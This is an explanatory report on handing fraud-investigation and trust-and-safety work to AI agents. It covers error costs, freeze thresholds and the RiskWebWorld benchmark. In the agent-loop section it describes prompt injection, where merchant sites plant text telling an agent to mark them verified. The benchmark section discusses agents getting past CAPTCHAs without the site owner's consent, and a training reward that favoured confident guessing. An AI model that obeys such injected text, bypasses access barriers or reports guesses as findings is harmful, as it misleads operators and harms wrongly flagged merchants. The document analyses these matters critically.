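# Delegating fraud investigation and trust-and-safety decisions to AI agents

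## Fraud and trust-and-safety work, and what an agent can take over

Fraud investigation in a bank or payment company means finding out whether a payment, an account or a business is genuine, and deciding what to do when it is not. Online platforms do related work, called trust and safety, in which staff look for scams, impersonators and hijacked accounts, and remove or ban them. In both fields, software has long picked odd-looking cases out of a very large volume of activity, and people have investigated them and decided what to do. Banks, payment companies and platforms are now handing some of that human work to AI agents, programs in which a language model chooses one action after another until it finishes a task. How much they can hand over depends on what the work involves.

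### From alert to disposition

Suppose a small web shop that sells bicycle parts usually takes about $8,000 a week in card payments, then takes $60,000 in one weekend. The steps that follow are ordinary ones.

Several companies have money at stake. The shop (the merchant) has a contract with an acquiring bank, which collects each payment from the bank that issued the customer's card. Often a payment company stands between the merchant and the acquiring bank and signs up many small merchants. If cardholders dispute their payments, the issuing banks take the money back (a charge-back), and the merchant has to cover it. If the merchant has emptied its account and disappeared, the loss passes to the payment company, if there is one, and then to the acquiring bank. Under the rules set out in *Merchant Processing* (2014), a handbook from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a US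 bank regulator, the acquiring bank is responsible for the payment company and the merchants it sponsors.

An alert is an automatic signal that a payment, account or post may be fraudulent or against the rules. Some monitoring software applies fixed rules, and some gives each payment a risk score and raises an alert when the score passes a threshold. Card-fraud teams also review a random sample of payments regardless of score, because otherwise they would miss kinds of fraud that are new to their model (Shuster, Zloof and colleagues, 2025, *FIA Framework*).

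Activity that triggers an alert may have an innocent explanation. FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, a chapter of the manual that US examiners use to check banks under the Bank Secrecy Act, gives the examples of an inheritance, a gift and a house sale, any of which can make an honest customer's account look strange. The bank's 30 days to report the activity start only when someone has reviewed it and found it suspicious, rather than when the alert appears.

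When an analyst opens a case, the file should already hold the merchant's name, main business, location and transaction volume, which FFIEC's *Risks Associated with Money Laundering and Terrorist Financing* lists as basic information. The analyst checks these details against outside sources. *RISK* (Chen, Tao and colleagues, 2025) describes the checks as staff at the payments firm Ant International define them. In the company register, the analyst looks for the shop's registration, licences, owners and related companies, partly to rule out a shell company. On the website, the analyst checks whether the domain's registered owner matches the company, whether the company's name stays the same from page to page, and whether the checkout page is on the shop's own domain. A bicycle shop, for example, can be a front through which a gambling site runs its card payments. The analyst then reviews the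 payment history, where OCC (2008) tells banks to watch volumes and charge-backs. A jump in sales is more suspicious if many customers are also disputing charges.

The analyst writes a finding, and the case gets a disposition: clear, escalate, freeze, report or ban. In the process FFIEC describes for reports to the authorities, the investigator documents conclusions and a recommendation, and a separate person or committee usually makes the final decision. The bank should record its reasons even when it decides not to report. In a small bank, one employee may do several of these jobs.

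Reporting and freezing are different acts, though the same case can lead to both. A report requires only suspicion, and FFIEC states explicitly that banks need not confirm the underlying crime. The bank is not allowed to tell the customer about the report. The shop's owner notices a freeze at once, but may get little explanation.

Much of the appeal of automation is that it can handle a large volume of alerts. Shuster and colleagues describe analysts worn down by the number of alerts, each of which must be handled carefully and documented. A bank cannot simply reduce alerts to match its staff, because FFIEC tells examiners that staffing alone should not determine the number of alerts and investigations.

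### The same work on platforms

Trust-and-safety teams have a similar queue. *Business Compromise Detection with Agentic AI and LLM-driven Knowledge Discovery* (Palma, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes one at Meta for the accounts businesses use to buy ads. Attackers hijack these accounts to run fraudulent ads, because an established account gets past the first risk checks. The reviewer asks whether the website behind the ad is new, whether the person who made the ad fits the account's history, and whether the payment pattern has changed, all questions that would be familiar to a payments analyst.

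A reviewer can see the same scam ad whether the account's owner ran it or a thief who stole the account did. Meta penalises owners who run scam ads, but an owner whose account was stolen should get it back along with a warning, so confusing the two cases punishes the victim.

Trust-and-safety work differs from payment fraud work mainly in the kind of question it involves. Whether a cardholder authorised a payment is a matter of fact, even when nobody can establish it, while whether an account impersonates or parodies a celebrity depends on the platform's rules and on how readers interpret the account. Wording can also mislead language models. *Operational Evidence Gaps for LLMs in Fraud Detection and Trust-and-Safety Workflows* (Gabani, 2026) cites an audit in which models rated identical sentences as more toxic in African American English than in standard American English. The difference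 between the two kinds of work is one of degree, though. Meta's hijacked-account queue is close to fraud work, and even there trained reviewers agree with the company's experts only 75 to 85 percent of the time.

### How an agent works a case

A GUI agent works through a graphical user interface, the pages and buttons that an employee would use. Chen, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *RiskWebWorld*, a test built from Ant International's own risk checks, set out the loop in detail:

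1. The software around the model gives it a screenshot, a text outline of the page in which each button and field has a number, the task, and a record of the steps so far.
2. The model replies with a note on whether its last action worked, a line or two to remember, its next goal, and an action, such as clicking element 33, typing a name into a field, scrolling or going back.
3. A browser carries out the action, and the model receives the page as it now stands.

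The loop ends when the model declares the task finished, after twenty steps, or after three failed actions in a row.

One task is to find a cargo ship's last port and destination, which helps an analyst tell whether goods that a merchant claims to have sold are really moving. The agent may get a written procedure, which tells it to remove the voyage number from the ship's name, search for the name on the tracking site MarineTraffic (or VesselFinder, if MarineTraffic is down), open the best match, and copy out the last port and destination. If the site doesn't have the information, the agent must leave the field empty. In a harder version, the agent gets only the goal and has to work out the procedure itself, which generally takes more steps.

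Operators, meaning the banks, payment companies and platforms that deploy an agent and act on its output, want this because much of the evidence can be reached only through a screen. Chen and colleagues argue in the earlier paper that ordinary scraping tools and crawlers cannot reach material that appears only after somebody clicks, types or waits. Company registers, customs portals, courier sites and a merchant's own checkout are often like that, and so are old internal systems that have no software interface. Connecting to each of them would be slow and sometimes impossible, whereas a GUI agent can in principle use the page as it is. In practice, websites put up CAPTCHAs and pop-ups, and the best models in *RiskWebWorld* completed about half the tasks.

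A less obvious difficulty is that the suspect wrote some of the evidence. In an attack called prompt injection, a merchant's website can include text that an agent mistakes for an instruction, such as one to record the business as verified. Gabani cites a large public competition in which such attacks succeeded against all 13 leading models, at rates between 0.5 and 8.5 percent per attempt. A fraudster who can open many shops can repeat the attack with each one.

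A tool-calling agent acts through defined software commands instead of operating a screen. The one at Meta has 31 commands, each with a narrow purpose, such as looking up the age of a website's domain or the history of an ad's creator. The model names a command, the software returns a structured answer, and the model either makes another call or gives its verdict. Palma and colleagues report that half of all reviews needed at most one call and that the average review took just under three minutes.

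For an operator, the main difference between tool-calling and GUI agents is permissions. The operator can let a tool-calling agent use the command that reads a payment history but not the one that freezes an account, and the agent then can't freeze accounts, whatever the model concludes. Permission to click is much broader, because an agent that can click to open a customer's file can also click "close account". The operator therefore has to restrict a GUI agent from outside the agent, for instance with a read-only login. Controlling individual commands is less effective when one of them can run arbitrary code. The system that Shuster and colleagues built has a tool that runs whatever code the model writes against a database of transactions, so what the system can do depends on the restrictions around that tool, which they run in an isolated virtual machine.

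### Four levels of delegation

Either kind of agent can have a small job or a large one, depending on how much it may do before a person steps in.

- Gather evidence: the agent looks up the bicycle shop in the company register and returns the owner's name and the registration date. The analyst does everything else.
- Recommend: the system of Shuster and colleagues investigates a card payment step by step and writes a report for the analyst, and a separate "detective" agent reads the report and classifies the payment as fraudulent or legitimate. An analyst can then accept that or not.
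- Take a reversible action: the agent holds the bicycle shop's payouts overnight, until an analyst has looked at the case.
- Decide finally: at Meta, software settles whether a business account has been hijacked, and enforcement follows. People review only some of the accounts that the company manages more closely, where a mistake would do most damage.

The levels are harder to separate in practice than on paper. If analysts accept nearly every recommendation without checking it enough, a tendency known as automation bias, the agent is in effect deciding. A "reversible" action can also do lasting harm. Holding back part of a merchant's money is an established practice, and the FDIC, the US deposit insurer, lists criteria for merchant reserve accounts among the controls it looks for in a bank. An operator can release a hold in a second, but that doesn't undo the harm to a shop that has already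 missed its rent because of it.

Little evidence has been published, especially for the higher levels. None of the 18 fraud and investigation sources that Gabani reviewed cleanly reported the time or dollar cost per decision, and none tested whether a model's stated confidence matched how often it was right. Only three had any evidence from human evaluation or from people using the system. Companies have reasons to keep such figures from fraudsters, so they may have measured these things without publishing the results. Gabani concludes that the research best supports designs in which conventional models make routine decisions and language models handle explanation, escalation and investigation.

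### Wrong facts and wrong judgements

A false positive is a legitimate person or payment that the operator treats as fraudulent, and a false negative is a fraudulent one that it treats as legitimate. How often each occurs depends partly on the base rate, which is the share of examined cases that are fraudulent. When fraud is rare, for example, even a good check will flag many honest people.

The study at Meta measured all of these for hijacked accounts rather than fraud. Experts judged 397 difficult accounts and found 50 of them hijacked, a base rate of about one in eight. (The paper also gives a figure of 60, but its error counts fit 50.) Deciding alone, the agent missed only 4 hijacked accounts but wrongly flagged 138 legitimate ones, so only one flag in four was correct. On another set of accounts, which the researchers had assembled so that about 70 percent were hijacked, four flags in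 five were correct. The difference in base rate alone is enough to produce a gap that large.

An operator cannot tell from these totals what went wrong. An agent can get a fact wrong. It may find a different company with the same name as the bicycle shop, or misremember what an earlier page said, as Chen and colleagues observed with small models on long tasks. It can also get the facts right and judge them badly, for example by reading correctly that the shop's company is three weeks old and concluding that the owner is a thief. Anyone can catch the wrong company by checking the register again, but no page will show that a three-week-old company is honest, so catching the bad judgment takes somebody who knows how new businesses behave. Empty fields fall somewhere between these two kinds of error. An analyst may see the same blank whether the register was offline or has no such company, and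 the two cases should not count the same.

At Meta, most of the agent's errors came from misjudging evidence it had already collected. In 109 of the 138 false positives, its records showed a change in the account's content, language or target country, and the business had made the change itself. (The researchers used a program to sort the errors and did not reread each case, so the count of 109 is approximate.) When they kept the agent's evidence but left the verdict to a separate stage of learned rules and probabilities, false positives fell from 138 to 41, while missed hijackings rose from 4 to 17. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much harm each kind of error does.

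People make the same kind of mistake. In one of these cases, a human reviewer passed the account as safe after seeing that an established business was paying for the ads and that the website was over a year old. The expert judged the account hijacked, and the rules also flagged it because its language and target country had changed and it had never advertised before.

Language models may be able to weigh evidence, not only collect it. Shuster and colleagues found that a model which read only their agent's reports classified card payments almost perfectly, scoring 98 to 99 percent on a measure that combines missed fraud and false alarms. However, one of their two datasets is a simulation, and simulated fraud tends to be cleaner than real fraud. The agent at Meta ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a light model from 2025, and Palma and colleagues did not let it check its own verdicts. A stronger model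 might judge these accounts better, but nobody has yet tested one on them.

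## What a wrong decision costs: a worked payment queue

When Palma and colleagues had learned rules make the final verdict at Meta instead of the agent, the system wrongly flagged 97 fewer accounts and missed 13 more hijackings. The change reduced total harm only if a missed hijacking does less than about seven and a half times the harm of a wrongful flag. Palma and colleagues counted the errors but did not estimate the resulting losses. To estimate them, an operator first has to decide whose losses to include.

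### Who pays for each mistake

Missed fraud hurts the victim first, and how much the victim recovers depends largely on the payment method. Cardholders can often get their money back through a chargeback, but victims of bank transfer fraud tend to recover less. Users bore around 85 percent of the losses from fraudulent credit transfers in the European Economic Area in 2024, according to Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus maintains low payment fraud levels despite rising European risk* (2025), because in many scams the victim authorises the payment. On Pix, Brazil's instant-payment system, transfers settle in seconds and the sending bank cannot reverse them. In 2025, only 9 percent of the money that victims contested and banks accepted as stolen was returned, according to central bank data cited in *PixSim* (Zeimarani, Khatib and colleagues, 2026), which describes a simulator of Pix fraud.

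A wrong decision costs the operator money in refunds, analysts' time, lost fees and lost customers. A customer whose account is wrongly frozen may lose much more. Someone whose wages go into the account can miss the rent, and a merchant that cannot pay a supplier can lose a week's trade. Few of these losses appear in the operator's books unless the customer complains or sues. A finding of fraud can also do harm well beyond the account, as it did to unemployment claimants in Michigan.

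The operator's own share of the cost of a wrong decision can look small. In *Solving the "false positives" problem in fraud prediction*, Wedge, Kanter and colleagues (2017) tested a new model against the card-fraud system then in use at the Spanish bank BBVA. For each legitimate purchase that a system blocked, they assumed an even chance that the customer would succeed on a second try, and otherwise charged the bank only its lost card fee, 1.75 percent of the price. BBVA's existing system blocked 289,124 legitimate purchases in the test. By this method, those blocks cost the bank about €319,000, or €1.10 each, which implies an average purchase of roughly €126. The method counts a missed fraud at its full value. It accounts fairly for the bank's losses but leaves out the shop's lost sale and the trouble caused to the customer.

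Including the customer's loss is difficult because someone has to measure it first. Zeimarani and colleagues based as many of their simulator's settings as they could on official documents or central bank data. They had no such source for the harm of wrongly blocking a payment, so they assumed it was 50 reais plus 2 percent of the amount.

### The threshold for freezing

Suppose an operator has settled on two figures: C_FP, the cost of freezing a legitimate customer, and C_FN, the cost of leaving a fraudster alone. Correct decisions cost nothing. If the probability of fraud in a case is p, then:

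- freezing costs (1 − p) × C_FP on average, because the customer is innocent with probability 1 − p;
- leaving the account alone costs p × C_FN on average.

Freezing is the cheaper choice when (1 − p) × C_FP is less than p × C_FN. Rearranged, the rule is to freeze when

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

*Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) gives the same derivation and credits it to Charles Elkan, a computer scientist. The threshold is one half when the two errors cost the same. If a missed fraud costs more, the threshold is lower, and the operator should freeze some customers who are probably innocent. With BBVA's average costs of €1.10 for a wrongful block and about €26 for a missed fraud, the threshold is 4 percent, so a bank following it would block a payment that had a 95 percent chance of being honest.

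Missed frauds also differ in size, so one threshold for every payment is too crude. *Instance-Dependent Cost-Sensitive Learning for Detecting Transfer Fraud* (2020) sets the threshold at a fixed cost of acting divided by the amount of the transfer. A €1,000 transfer with a 10 percent chance of fraud carries an expected loss of €100, so the bank should treat it as fraud if acting costs less than that. Wedge and colleagues' new model at first cut wrongful blocks from 289,124 to 53,592 and missed only about 500 more frauds than BBVA's system. But it raised the bank's total cost from €445,000 to €678,000, because the frauds it missed were larger. When they weighted each score by the size of the payment, wrongful blocks rose to 133,254 and the total cost fell to €255,000.

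The rule also works only if p matches the actual rate of fraud. An agent that reports 30 percent for cases where 10 percent are fraudulent will freeze people it would have left alone with the correct figure.

### Ten thousand alerts

The queue and costs below are invented. An agent examines 10,000 alerts, 5 percent of which are fraudulent. It correctly identifies 90 percent of the frauds and 90 percent of the legitimate customers.

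| | Fraudulent | Legitimate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent flags | 450 | 950 | 1,400 |
| Agent clears | 50 | 8,550 | 8,600 |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

The agent is right nine times in ten, but only 32 percent of its flags (450 of 1,400) are correct because the queue has nineteen legitimate customers for every fraudster.

Suppose a missed fraud costs $800 and a wrongful freeze costs $150. The $150 is a guess, but $800 is realistic for bank transfers. *Open Banking Payments & Fraud Monitor* (Delesalle and Davey, 2026) puts the average fraudulent payment made through UK open banking, in which an outside app starts a transfer from the customer's bank account, at £676 in early 2026. Its average for UK payments more widely is £266 in 2025.

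If the operator freezes everyone the agent flags, the 50 missed frauds cost $40,000 and the 950 wrongful freezes cost $142,500, for a total of $182,500. Freezing nobody would let through all 500 frauds and cost $400,000. The threshold for freezing a customer is a fraud probability of $150 / ($800 + $150), or about 16 percent. As a group, the flagged customers are above the threshold, with a fraud rate of 32 percent, and the cleared customers are far below it, at 0.6 percent.

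If people review all 1,400 flags before any freeze, at $20 each, the review costs $28,000. If the reviewers clear 80 percent of the innocent customers and wrongly release 5 percent of the frauds, 190 wrongful freezes remain, costing $28,500. The reviewers release 22.5 frauds on average, in addition to the 50 that the agent missed, and together these cost $58,000. The total is $114,500, which is $68,000 less than without review.

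Other reviewers might trust the agent more, a tendency that experiments on automation bias have measured. Suppose they free only 20 percent of the innocent and release no fraud. The remaining 760 wrongful freezes cost $114,000, and the 50 missed frauds still cost $40,000. Adding $28,000 for review brings the total to $182,000, and the review saves only $28,500. On paper the process looks the same as the good one, because a person checks every flag, and these reviewers even have the better record on fraud because they release none.

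### When a wrongful freeze costs more

The $150 matters more than any other number in the example. The table keeps everything else fixed.

| Cost of a wrongful freeze | Threshold | Agent alone | Reviewers free 80% of the innocent | Reviewers free 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | 6% | $87,500 | $95,500 | $106,000 |
| $150 | 16% | $182,500 | $114,500 | $182,000 |
| $400 | 33% | $420,000 | $162,000 | $372,000 |
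| $1,500 | 65% | $1,465,000 | $371,000 | $1,208,000 |

When a wrongful freeze costs about $379, the threshold reaches 32 percent, the share of the agent's flags that are correct. Above that cost, freezing everyone the agent flags does more harm than switching the agent off and accepting the $400,000 of fraud. At $1,500, a plausible figure for a shop that loses a week's takings, even using the good reviewers is only slightly better than doing nothing.

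In the $50 row, review costs more than it saves. An operator that counts only its own losses may well be in that row, and by its own accounts it would be sensible to let the agent freeze people without review. If the customer's losses bring the real cost to $400, that choice adds $258,000 in harm compared with good review, and most of it falls on people whose losses the operator didn't count. I think this is the strongest reason not to leave the choice of C_FP to the operator alone.

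### How often real flags are wrong

"False-positive rate" can mean either the share of legitimate customers the agent flags or the share of its flags that are wrong. In the invented queue, these are 10 percent and 68 percent. Published figures are often the second kind, which looks worse and depends heavily on the base rate of fraud.

By that measure, real systems have often done worse than the invented agent. In rule-based monitoring for money laundering, more than 90 to 95 percent of alerts are often reported to be false (Nahimana and Gaba, 2026, *Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money*). When BBVA's system was set to catch at least 89 percent of fraud, fewer than 12 percent of its flags were right. That test used only payments from cards that had suffered fraud at some point, so the share of correct flags was probably even lower across all the bank's cards.

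An operator can make its flags more reliable by accepting more missed cases. Nahimana and Gaba tuned a model on simulated data until about nine in ten of its flags were right. It then raised 72 alerts in 1.43 million transactions and caught 64 of about 1,400 cases of laundering.

The base rate in the invented queue is 5 percent only because monitoring software has already picked out the odd-looking payments. Fraud is far rarer among all payments. The Central Bank of Ireland's *Payment fraud increases by 27% to reach €179 million in 2025* (2026) puts it at about 1 payment in 10,000, and Delesalle and Davey put it at about 1 in 2,500 for UK payments. If the same agent worked through 10,000 unscreened payments at the UK rate, 4 would be fraudulent and the agent would flag about 1,000 honest customers. Roughly one flag in 280 would be correct.

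Figures for what wrongful declines cost are weaker, and most come from businesses with a commercial interest in the subject. Wedge and colleagues quote a 2015 report from Javelin Strategy & Research, a market-research firm, which estimated wrongly blocked sales at $118 billion and card fraud at $9 billion. The report also found that 32 percent of shoppers stopped using a merchant after a decline. Crowdfund Insider's *False Declines Costing Merchants More than Fraud, Report Claims* (2025) repeats an estimate from Chargebacks911, which sells payment-dispute services, that fraud filters can block 75 times as much legitimate revenue as the fraud they stop. Neither comparison is like for like, because the merchant keeps the goods when a sale is blocked and the customer may pay another way. Official statistics would be better evidence, but they tend to concentrate on fraud. Delesalle and Davey,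 for example, break fraud down by payment type, customer and channel, but don't count the honest payments stopped.

### What the totals hide

If the agent had an independent 10 percent chance of error on each legitimate customer, it would wrongly freeze between about 890 and 1,010 customers of all kinds in 19 of 20 queues. But one agent applies the same habits to every case. Suppose 600 of the legitimate customers are businesses less than a month old, and the agent treats every new business as a front. If it freezes all 600 and wrongly freezes 350 other customers, its accuracy is still 90 percent and the cost in the table is unchanged, but no new business gets through. Something like this happened at Meta, where most of the agent's wrongful flags involved a change the business had made itself.

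Human reviewers have blind spots too, but twenty reviewers are unlikely to share all of them. A second model may help less as a checker than a second person would. The nearest evidence comes from the prompt-injection competition that Gabani cites, where attacks carried over from one company's model to another's, though it did not test ordinary mistakes.

Fraudsters also look for whatever gets through. Strong authentication has reduced card fraud in Europe, according to a joint report by the European Central Bank and the EBA, the EU's banking authority, but newer frauds often target payments exempt from the check or manipulate the real customer into passing it. Delesalle and Davey found that fraud through one payment app sometimes rose at one bank for a while and then seemed to move to another, though they warn that late reporting could produce the same pattern. In the invented queue, if the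 agent stays the same but fraudsters learn enough to raise its miss rate from 10 to 30 percent, the cost of missed fraud rises from $40,000 to $120,000.

The operator may not notice, because it learns the truth about only some of its decisions. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (2022) points out that a declined purchase can never prove fraudulent. A fraud that was cleared comes to light only if the victim notices and complains. *Doing good by fighting fraud* (2021) shows both problems in one trial. Over three months, a large app sent 12,474 suspicious payments to an automatic check, which passed 7,612 and blocked 4,862. Only 12 of the passed payments led to charge-backs, though some victims may not have reported the fraud. The app did not share its data on false positives, so outsiders cannot tell how many of the blocked payments were honest.

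Reviewing flagged cases won't catch the 50 missed frauds, because they are among the 8,600 cleared cases that no reviewer sees. The operator has to check a random sample of cleared cases as well. At $20 each, 500 checks would cost $10,000 and find about three frauds. If 149 random checks find no fraud, the operator can say with 95 percent confidence that fewer than 2 percent of cleared cases are fraudulent. Lowering that limit to 0.1 percent would require 2,995 random checks that find no fraud.

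*When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (Deng, 2026) builds a procedure on this idea. A model scores each payment, and software may approve payments with low scores or block those with high scores only when random audits show that the error rate in that range is under a set limit. A person reviews everything else. The audits are always somewhat out of date because it can take weeks to learn whether a payment was fraudulent, so the procedure adds an allowance for how fast fraud might be changing. Deng proves that without some assumption about that change, no record of past cases is enough to guarantee today's error rate.

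In simulated audits on three public datasets, software could handle 67 to 84 percent of cases, assuming no change in fraud. People still had to review 24 to 46 percent. The two shares add up to more than 100 percent in each dataset because an audit of an automated case also counts as a review. Automatic approval was far easier to justify than automatic blocking. At most 5 percent of blocked payments could be legitimate, and blocking met that limit only in the dataset of Bitcoin transactions. When Deng instead allowed for the error rate to worsen in each period by a fortieth of the permitted limit, the automated share fell to about 5 percent in both card-payment datasets. On a fourth dataset, of synthetic account applications, even a much larger allowance made almost no difference, so an operator cannot rely on another's figure.

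### Dividing cases between machine and reviewers

The $20 cost per case does not account for whether a reviewer is available in time. A bank on Pix may hold a suspicious payment for 30 minutes during the day or 60 at night, and in the simulation by Zeimarani and colleagues the payment goes through if no analyst has reached it by then. Under one fixed rule, 52 percent of alerts expired unread when analysts were spread evenly over the day, compared with 2 percent when the same number of working hours was scheduled to match the daily pattern of payments. Review time and analysts' accuracy are assumptions in the simulator, so the exact figures may not carry over to a real bank.

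An operator can also choose which cases people see. In learning to defer, software estimates whether the machine or a particular person is more likely to be right about each case, and assigns the case accordingly. In a busy team, the simplest version fails if one analyst is better than everyone else at everything, because it sends that analyst the whole queue. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* argues that such an analyst is better used on the hard cases where colleagues are most likely to go wrong.

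Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, tested a method that respects each person's limit. Most of them work at Feedzai, a company that sells fraud-detection software. They used a million synthetic applications for bank accounts, modelled on real ones, of which 1.1 percent were fraudulent. One model raised alerts, and nine simulated analysts and a second model, the classifier, shared the job of deciding them. The method has three parts:

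1. The classifier estimates the probability that an application is fraudulent.
2. Another model estimates how likely each analyst is to be right about it, having learned from past alerts that each went to one analyst at random.
3. A solver takes a batch of alerts and finds the assignment with the best expected result, given how many cases each analyst can handle.

In the paper's main setting, rejecting an honest applicant cost 0.057 times as much as accepting a fraudulent one, compared with 0.19 times in the invented queue. The costs below are per 100 alerts, with one missed fraud as the unit. When the alert model flagged 5 percent of honest applicants, rejecting every flagged applicant cost 4.79 and leaving every alert to the classifier cost 4.58. Assigning alerts randomly among the analysts and the classifier cost 4.0, an earlier deferral method cost 3.63, and the new method cost 3.4.

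Across six settings with different costs and alert rates, the average saving was 8.4 percent. In one of them, where wrongful rejections cost the least, the method did no better than random assignment. In that setting, the model of the analysts ranked their chances of being right less accurately than random guessing would.

The results are encouraging for routing, but they are little evidence of how much work an agent could take over. The classifier received about a tenth of the alerts, the same share as each analyst, so the experiment didn't test a system in which the machine decides most cases. The analysts were formulas whose errors depended on the features of each application, and real people's errors may not follow those features so closely. Simulation is common in this field because it lacks large public records of real analysts' decisions. *FiFAR* (2023), a dataset built for testing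 such methods, has 50 analysts, all synthetic.

Alves and colleagues warn that routing could give the best analyst the hardest cases and, as a result, the worst record. They suggest also giving every analyst some randomly chosen cases, so that a manager can compare analysts fairly and the software can detect when someone's judgment changes.

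## RiskWebWorld: screen-operating agents on real risk-checking tasks

*RiskWebWorld*, which Chen and colleagues at Ant International published in April 2026, found that the best GUI agents tested in early 2026 were right about half the time on real risk-checking tasks, compared with nine times in ten for the agent in the invented payment queue. The result covers only gathering evidence, the lowest level of delegation.

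### The tasks

Ant International already uses AI agents for this work. Chen and colleagues started from more than 10,000 tasks in the company's production system and kept 1,070. Experts had written a procedure for 443 of these. The other 627 have none, because conditions change too much or no fixed route leads to the answer. Each of the 443 appears twice, once with its procedure and once without, which brings the total to 1,513 tasks. An agent works without written instructions on about seven in ten of them. The last column below shows the best score any model reached in each area.

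| Area | Tasks | What the agent looks for | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products | 332 | Legal restrictions, customs codes, odd prices | 49.7% |
| Customers | 245 | Public records of an email address, phone number or identity | 56.3% |
| Merchants | 194 | Registration, licences, owners | 38.7% |
| Website identity | 178 | Whether the site works and its registered owner matches the company | 60.7% |
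| Payment channels | 174 | Who processes payments, and whether the checkout belongs to the site | 39.1% |
| Shipping | 166 | Where a parcel or a ship is | 56.6% |
| Customs | 116 | Whether a declaration is complete and the goods have cleared | 69.8% |
| Website content | 108 | Whether brand and company details agree from page to page | 54.6% |

The limit of 20 steps per task also comes from production, where slow agents cost too much.

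In the ship-tracking task described earlier, the agent must report whether the search worked, the ship's last port, and its destination. Chen and colleagues compare such answers with an answer key. Numbers and other exact values must match the key. A second language model judges whether free-text answers, including those for the ship task, are correct. A model's score is the share of tasks it answers correctly.

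A ship's last port changes with each port it visits, so an answer key written in one month may be out of date by the next, and an agent that read the page correctly could be marked wrong. Chen and colleagues removed tasks that would soon expire, such as checks on flash sales, but they do not explain how they kept answers like a ship's last port current.

### Scores

Gemini 3 Pro scored highest at 49.1 percent, followed by GPT-5.2 at 48.7 percent. They effectively tied, since the difference is only about six tasks. Qwen3-VL-235B, which anyone can download, was close behind at 47.1 percent, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 32.4 percent.

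Models built for operating screens did far worse. Of the five that Chen and colleagues tested, three solved none of the tasks and one solved 1.4 percent. These models could often describe a sensible next step but issued an impossible command, such as clicking a button number that was not on the page. After the error message, they tended to try much the same thing again.

The fifth specialised model, BU-30B, scored 32.4 percent, but it had the advantage of being trained on data from the browser software that the benchmark also uses. When Chen and colleagues replaced the long standard instructions with a short version, its score fell to 15.9 percent, while the general model it was built from dropped only from 24.2 to 21.8 percent. An operator that chose BU-30B for its published score and then wrote its own instructions could lose half of that performance.

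Differences between areas matter more to an operator than the overall ranking. Customs checks have the highest scores because the task specifies the website and the pages follow a predictable order. To check a merchant or a payment channel, the agent has to explore several unfamiliar sites and carry details from one to the next. No model got 40 percent of those checks right, and they are the closest to the decision about the bicycle shop. A model's overall score can also hide complete failure in one area. Kimi K2.5 solved half of the shipping tasks but none of the payment-channel tasks.

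### Blocked paths and scattered evidence

The strongest models rarely fumbled a click. Chen and colleagues trace their failures to two other causes, and illustrate each with one recorded run.

In the first run, Gemini 3 Pro was working on a shipping task when the main tracking site blocked it. It correctly moved to the fallback site, but that site returned a "page not found" error, and the model did not search elsewhere. In the second, Qwen3.5-397B was checking a shop's payment channels. It reached the right pages and found useful details, but it failed to connect the right ones among many products, categories and payment signs, and its answer was wrong.

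The first failure leaves the analyst with a gap to fill, while the second produces a finding that looks complete and has the right pages in the record behind it. A reviewer in a hurry would probably accept that finding.

It is also debatable whether Gemini's run was a failure. Chen and colleagues want agents to search beyond the sites they have been given, and *RiskWebWorld* gives no credit to an agent that tries the two approved sources and then reports that neither worked. An operator may prefer such an agent, because a port name from an unknown third site could be out of date or planted.

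### Barriers and permission

Some sites use CAPTCHAs, which ask visitors to prove they are human, to keep software out. Chen and colleagues group these with slow pages and cookie pop-ups, which aren't aimed at software, as obstacles that an agent should be able to handle. The paper's ethics statement covers private data and the isolation of the test browsers, but not whether site owners have agreed to automated visits.

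A bank or payment company needs to consider whether its agent is allowed past such a check before considering whether it can get past. The owner of a company register who adds one has chosen to restrict automated visitors, and may have written that restriction into the terms of use. The company can ask the owner for access, pay for a data feed, or leave the lookup to an analyst. An agent that stopped at every such barrier and passed the case to a person would score lower on *RiskWebWorld*, but it would be the better one to deploy. Chen and colleagues do not report how many tasks involve these barriers, so it is unclear how much of the shortfall a more capable model should close.

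### What a correct answer is worth

The correct answer to a *RiskWebWorld* task is usually a fact, for example that a ship last called at Singapore. Somebody still has to decide whether that fact fits the merchant's story. A few areas come closer to judgement, since a payment-channel task can involve recognising a high-risk way of paying, but the score still depends on matching the answer key. An agent could therefore score 100 percent and still misjudge its evidence as often as the agent at Meta did.

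The score also doesn't show whether agents gave a wrong answer or no answer on the other half of the tasks, and neither the main results nor the appendix separates the two. Suppose two agents each check 100 merchants and get 49 right. The first leaves the other 51 blank, and an analyst does those by hand. The second gives 51 wrong answers that look like the right ones. The analyst can't tell them apart and has to redo all 100, so the second agent has saved no work. If the analyst trusts the answers, some of those 51 merchants will have another company's owner or registration date in their files, and an operator may freeze those merchants as a result.

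Chen and colleagues probably have the data to make the distinction. Every run that the agent ends itself closes with a declaration of success or failure, and under the standard instructions the agent must declare failure if any part of the answer is missing or uncertain. Comparing those declarations with the answer key would show how often each model was confidently wrong. (The same instructions also include the line "Make the user happy", which is odd advice for an investigator.)

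The score also does not show what share of Ant International's daily work an agent could do, because of how Chen and colleagues chose the tasks. They removed tasks that a GUI agent could not answer, which makes the test easier than the real queue, where nobody knows in advance which tasks an agent cannot answer. But they also removed duplicates, which may well lower the score, since the most frequent checks could be the easy ones. Including 443 tasks a second time without their written procedures probably lowers it further. The published scores pool both versions, so they do not show how much a written procedure helps.

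### Training on the same kind of work

Training on such tasks helps a great deal. Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-8B, a small model, on 640 tasks from a different period of the production system. It attempted each task four times. A larger model graded the attempts, and training then made the small model more likely to act as it had in the better ones. Its score on *RiskWebWorld* rose from 20.2 to 36.4 percent, above Claude Sonnet 4.5 but well below the largest model in its own family. A second small model's score rose from 12.2 to 20.0 percent.

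The grading scheme rewarded guessing, which is a flaw for this kind of work. A correct answer earned 1 point, or slightly less if the agent took more steps than its quickest attempt. A reasonable attempt that failed earned 0.3, and just finishing in time earned 0.1. The scheme never deducted points for a wrong answer, so an unsure agent did better on average by guessing than by admitting that it had not found the answer. The small deduction for extra steps also discouraged it from checking. An operator that trains its own agent could fix this by penalizing wrong answers more than blank ones, in proportion to the harm each does.

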